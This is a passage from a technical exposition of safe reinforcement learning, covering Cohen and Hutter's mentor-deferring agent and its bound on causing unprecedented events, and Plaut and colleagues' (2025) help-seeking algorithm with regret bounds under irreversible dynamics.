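Under geometric discounting, this agent also comes to match or exceed the mentor's value, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. It has a safety guarantee as well. Let E be an event that has not yet happened, and let μ_E be an environment that behaves like μ until E happens and pays 0 for ever afterwards. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

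(1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. If this weight is 0.001, β = 0.99999 keeps the risk below 1 per cent.

The destruction theorems use a twin environment that rewards an untested plan for ever, and this proof reverses that idea. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays constant. With high probability, the weight of μ does not fall far, so the weight of μ_E stays above 1 − β and the agent always considers μ_E. An action that causes E therefore has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

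The designers do not have to describe or even anticipate E. But the environment class must contain μ_E, and Cohen and Hutter ensure this by limiting the computation needed to recognise E. The guarantee is also weak for events that take a long program to describe, because a simplicity prior halves the weight of μ_E for every extra bit. It also discourages the agent from causing beneficial events that have never happened before as much as it discourages disasters, unless the mentor brings them about.

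The agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. With probability 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

### Competing with the mentor from the start

Cohen and Hutter still compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's history, and because of traps they give no bound on regret. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that this kind of comparison counts an agent in "hell" as successful. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state and acts independently. Their algorithm asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than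 time, even when some mistakes are permanent.

This result requires much stronger assumptions about the environment. It must be an MDP with observable states, though there may be infinitely many of them. The agent must also be able to measure how similar two states are, and what it learns in one state must carry over to similar ones. The bound on regret after T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. With ten dimensions, and ignoring constant factors, the bound on average regret per step falls by only about half over the first million steps.
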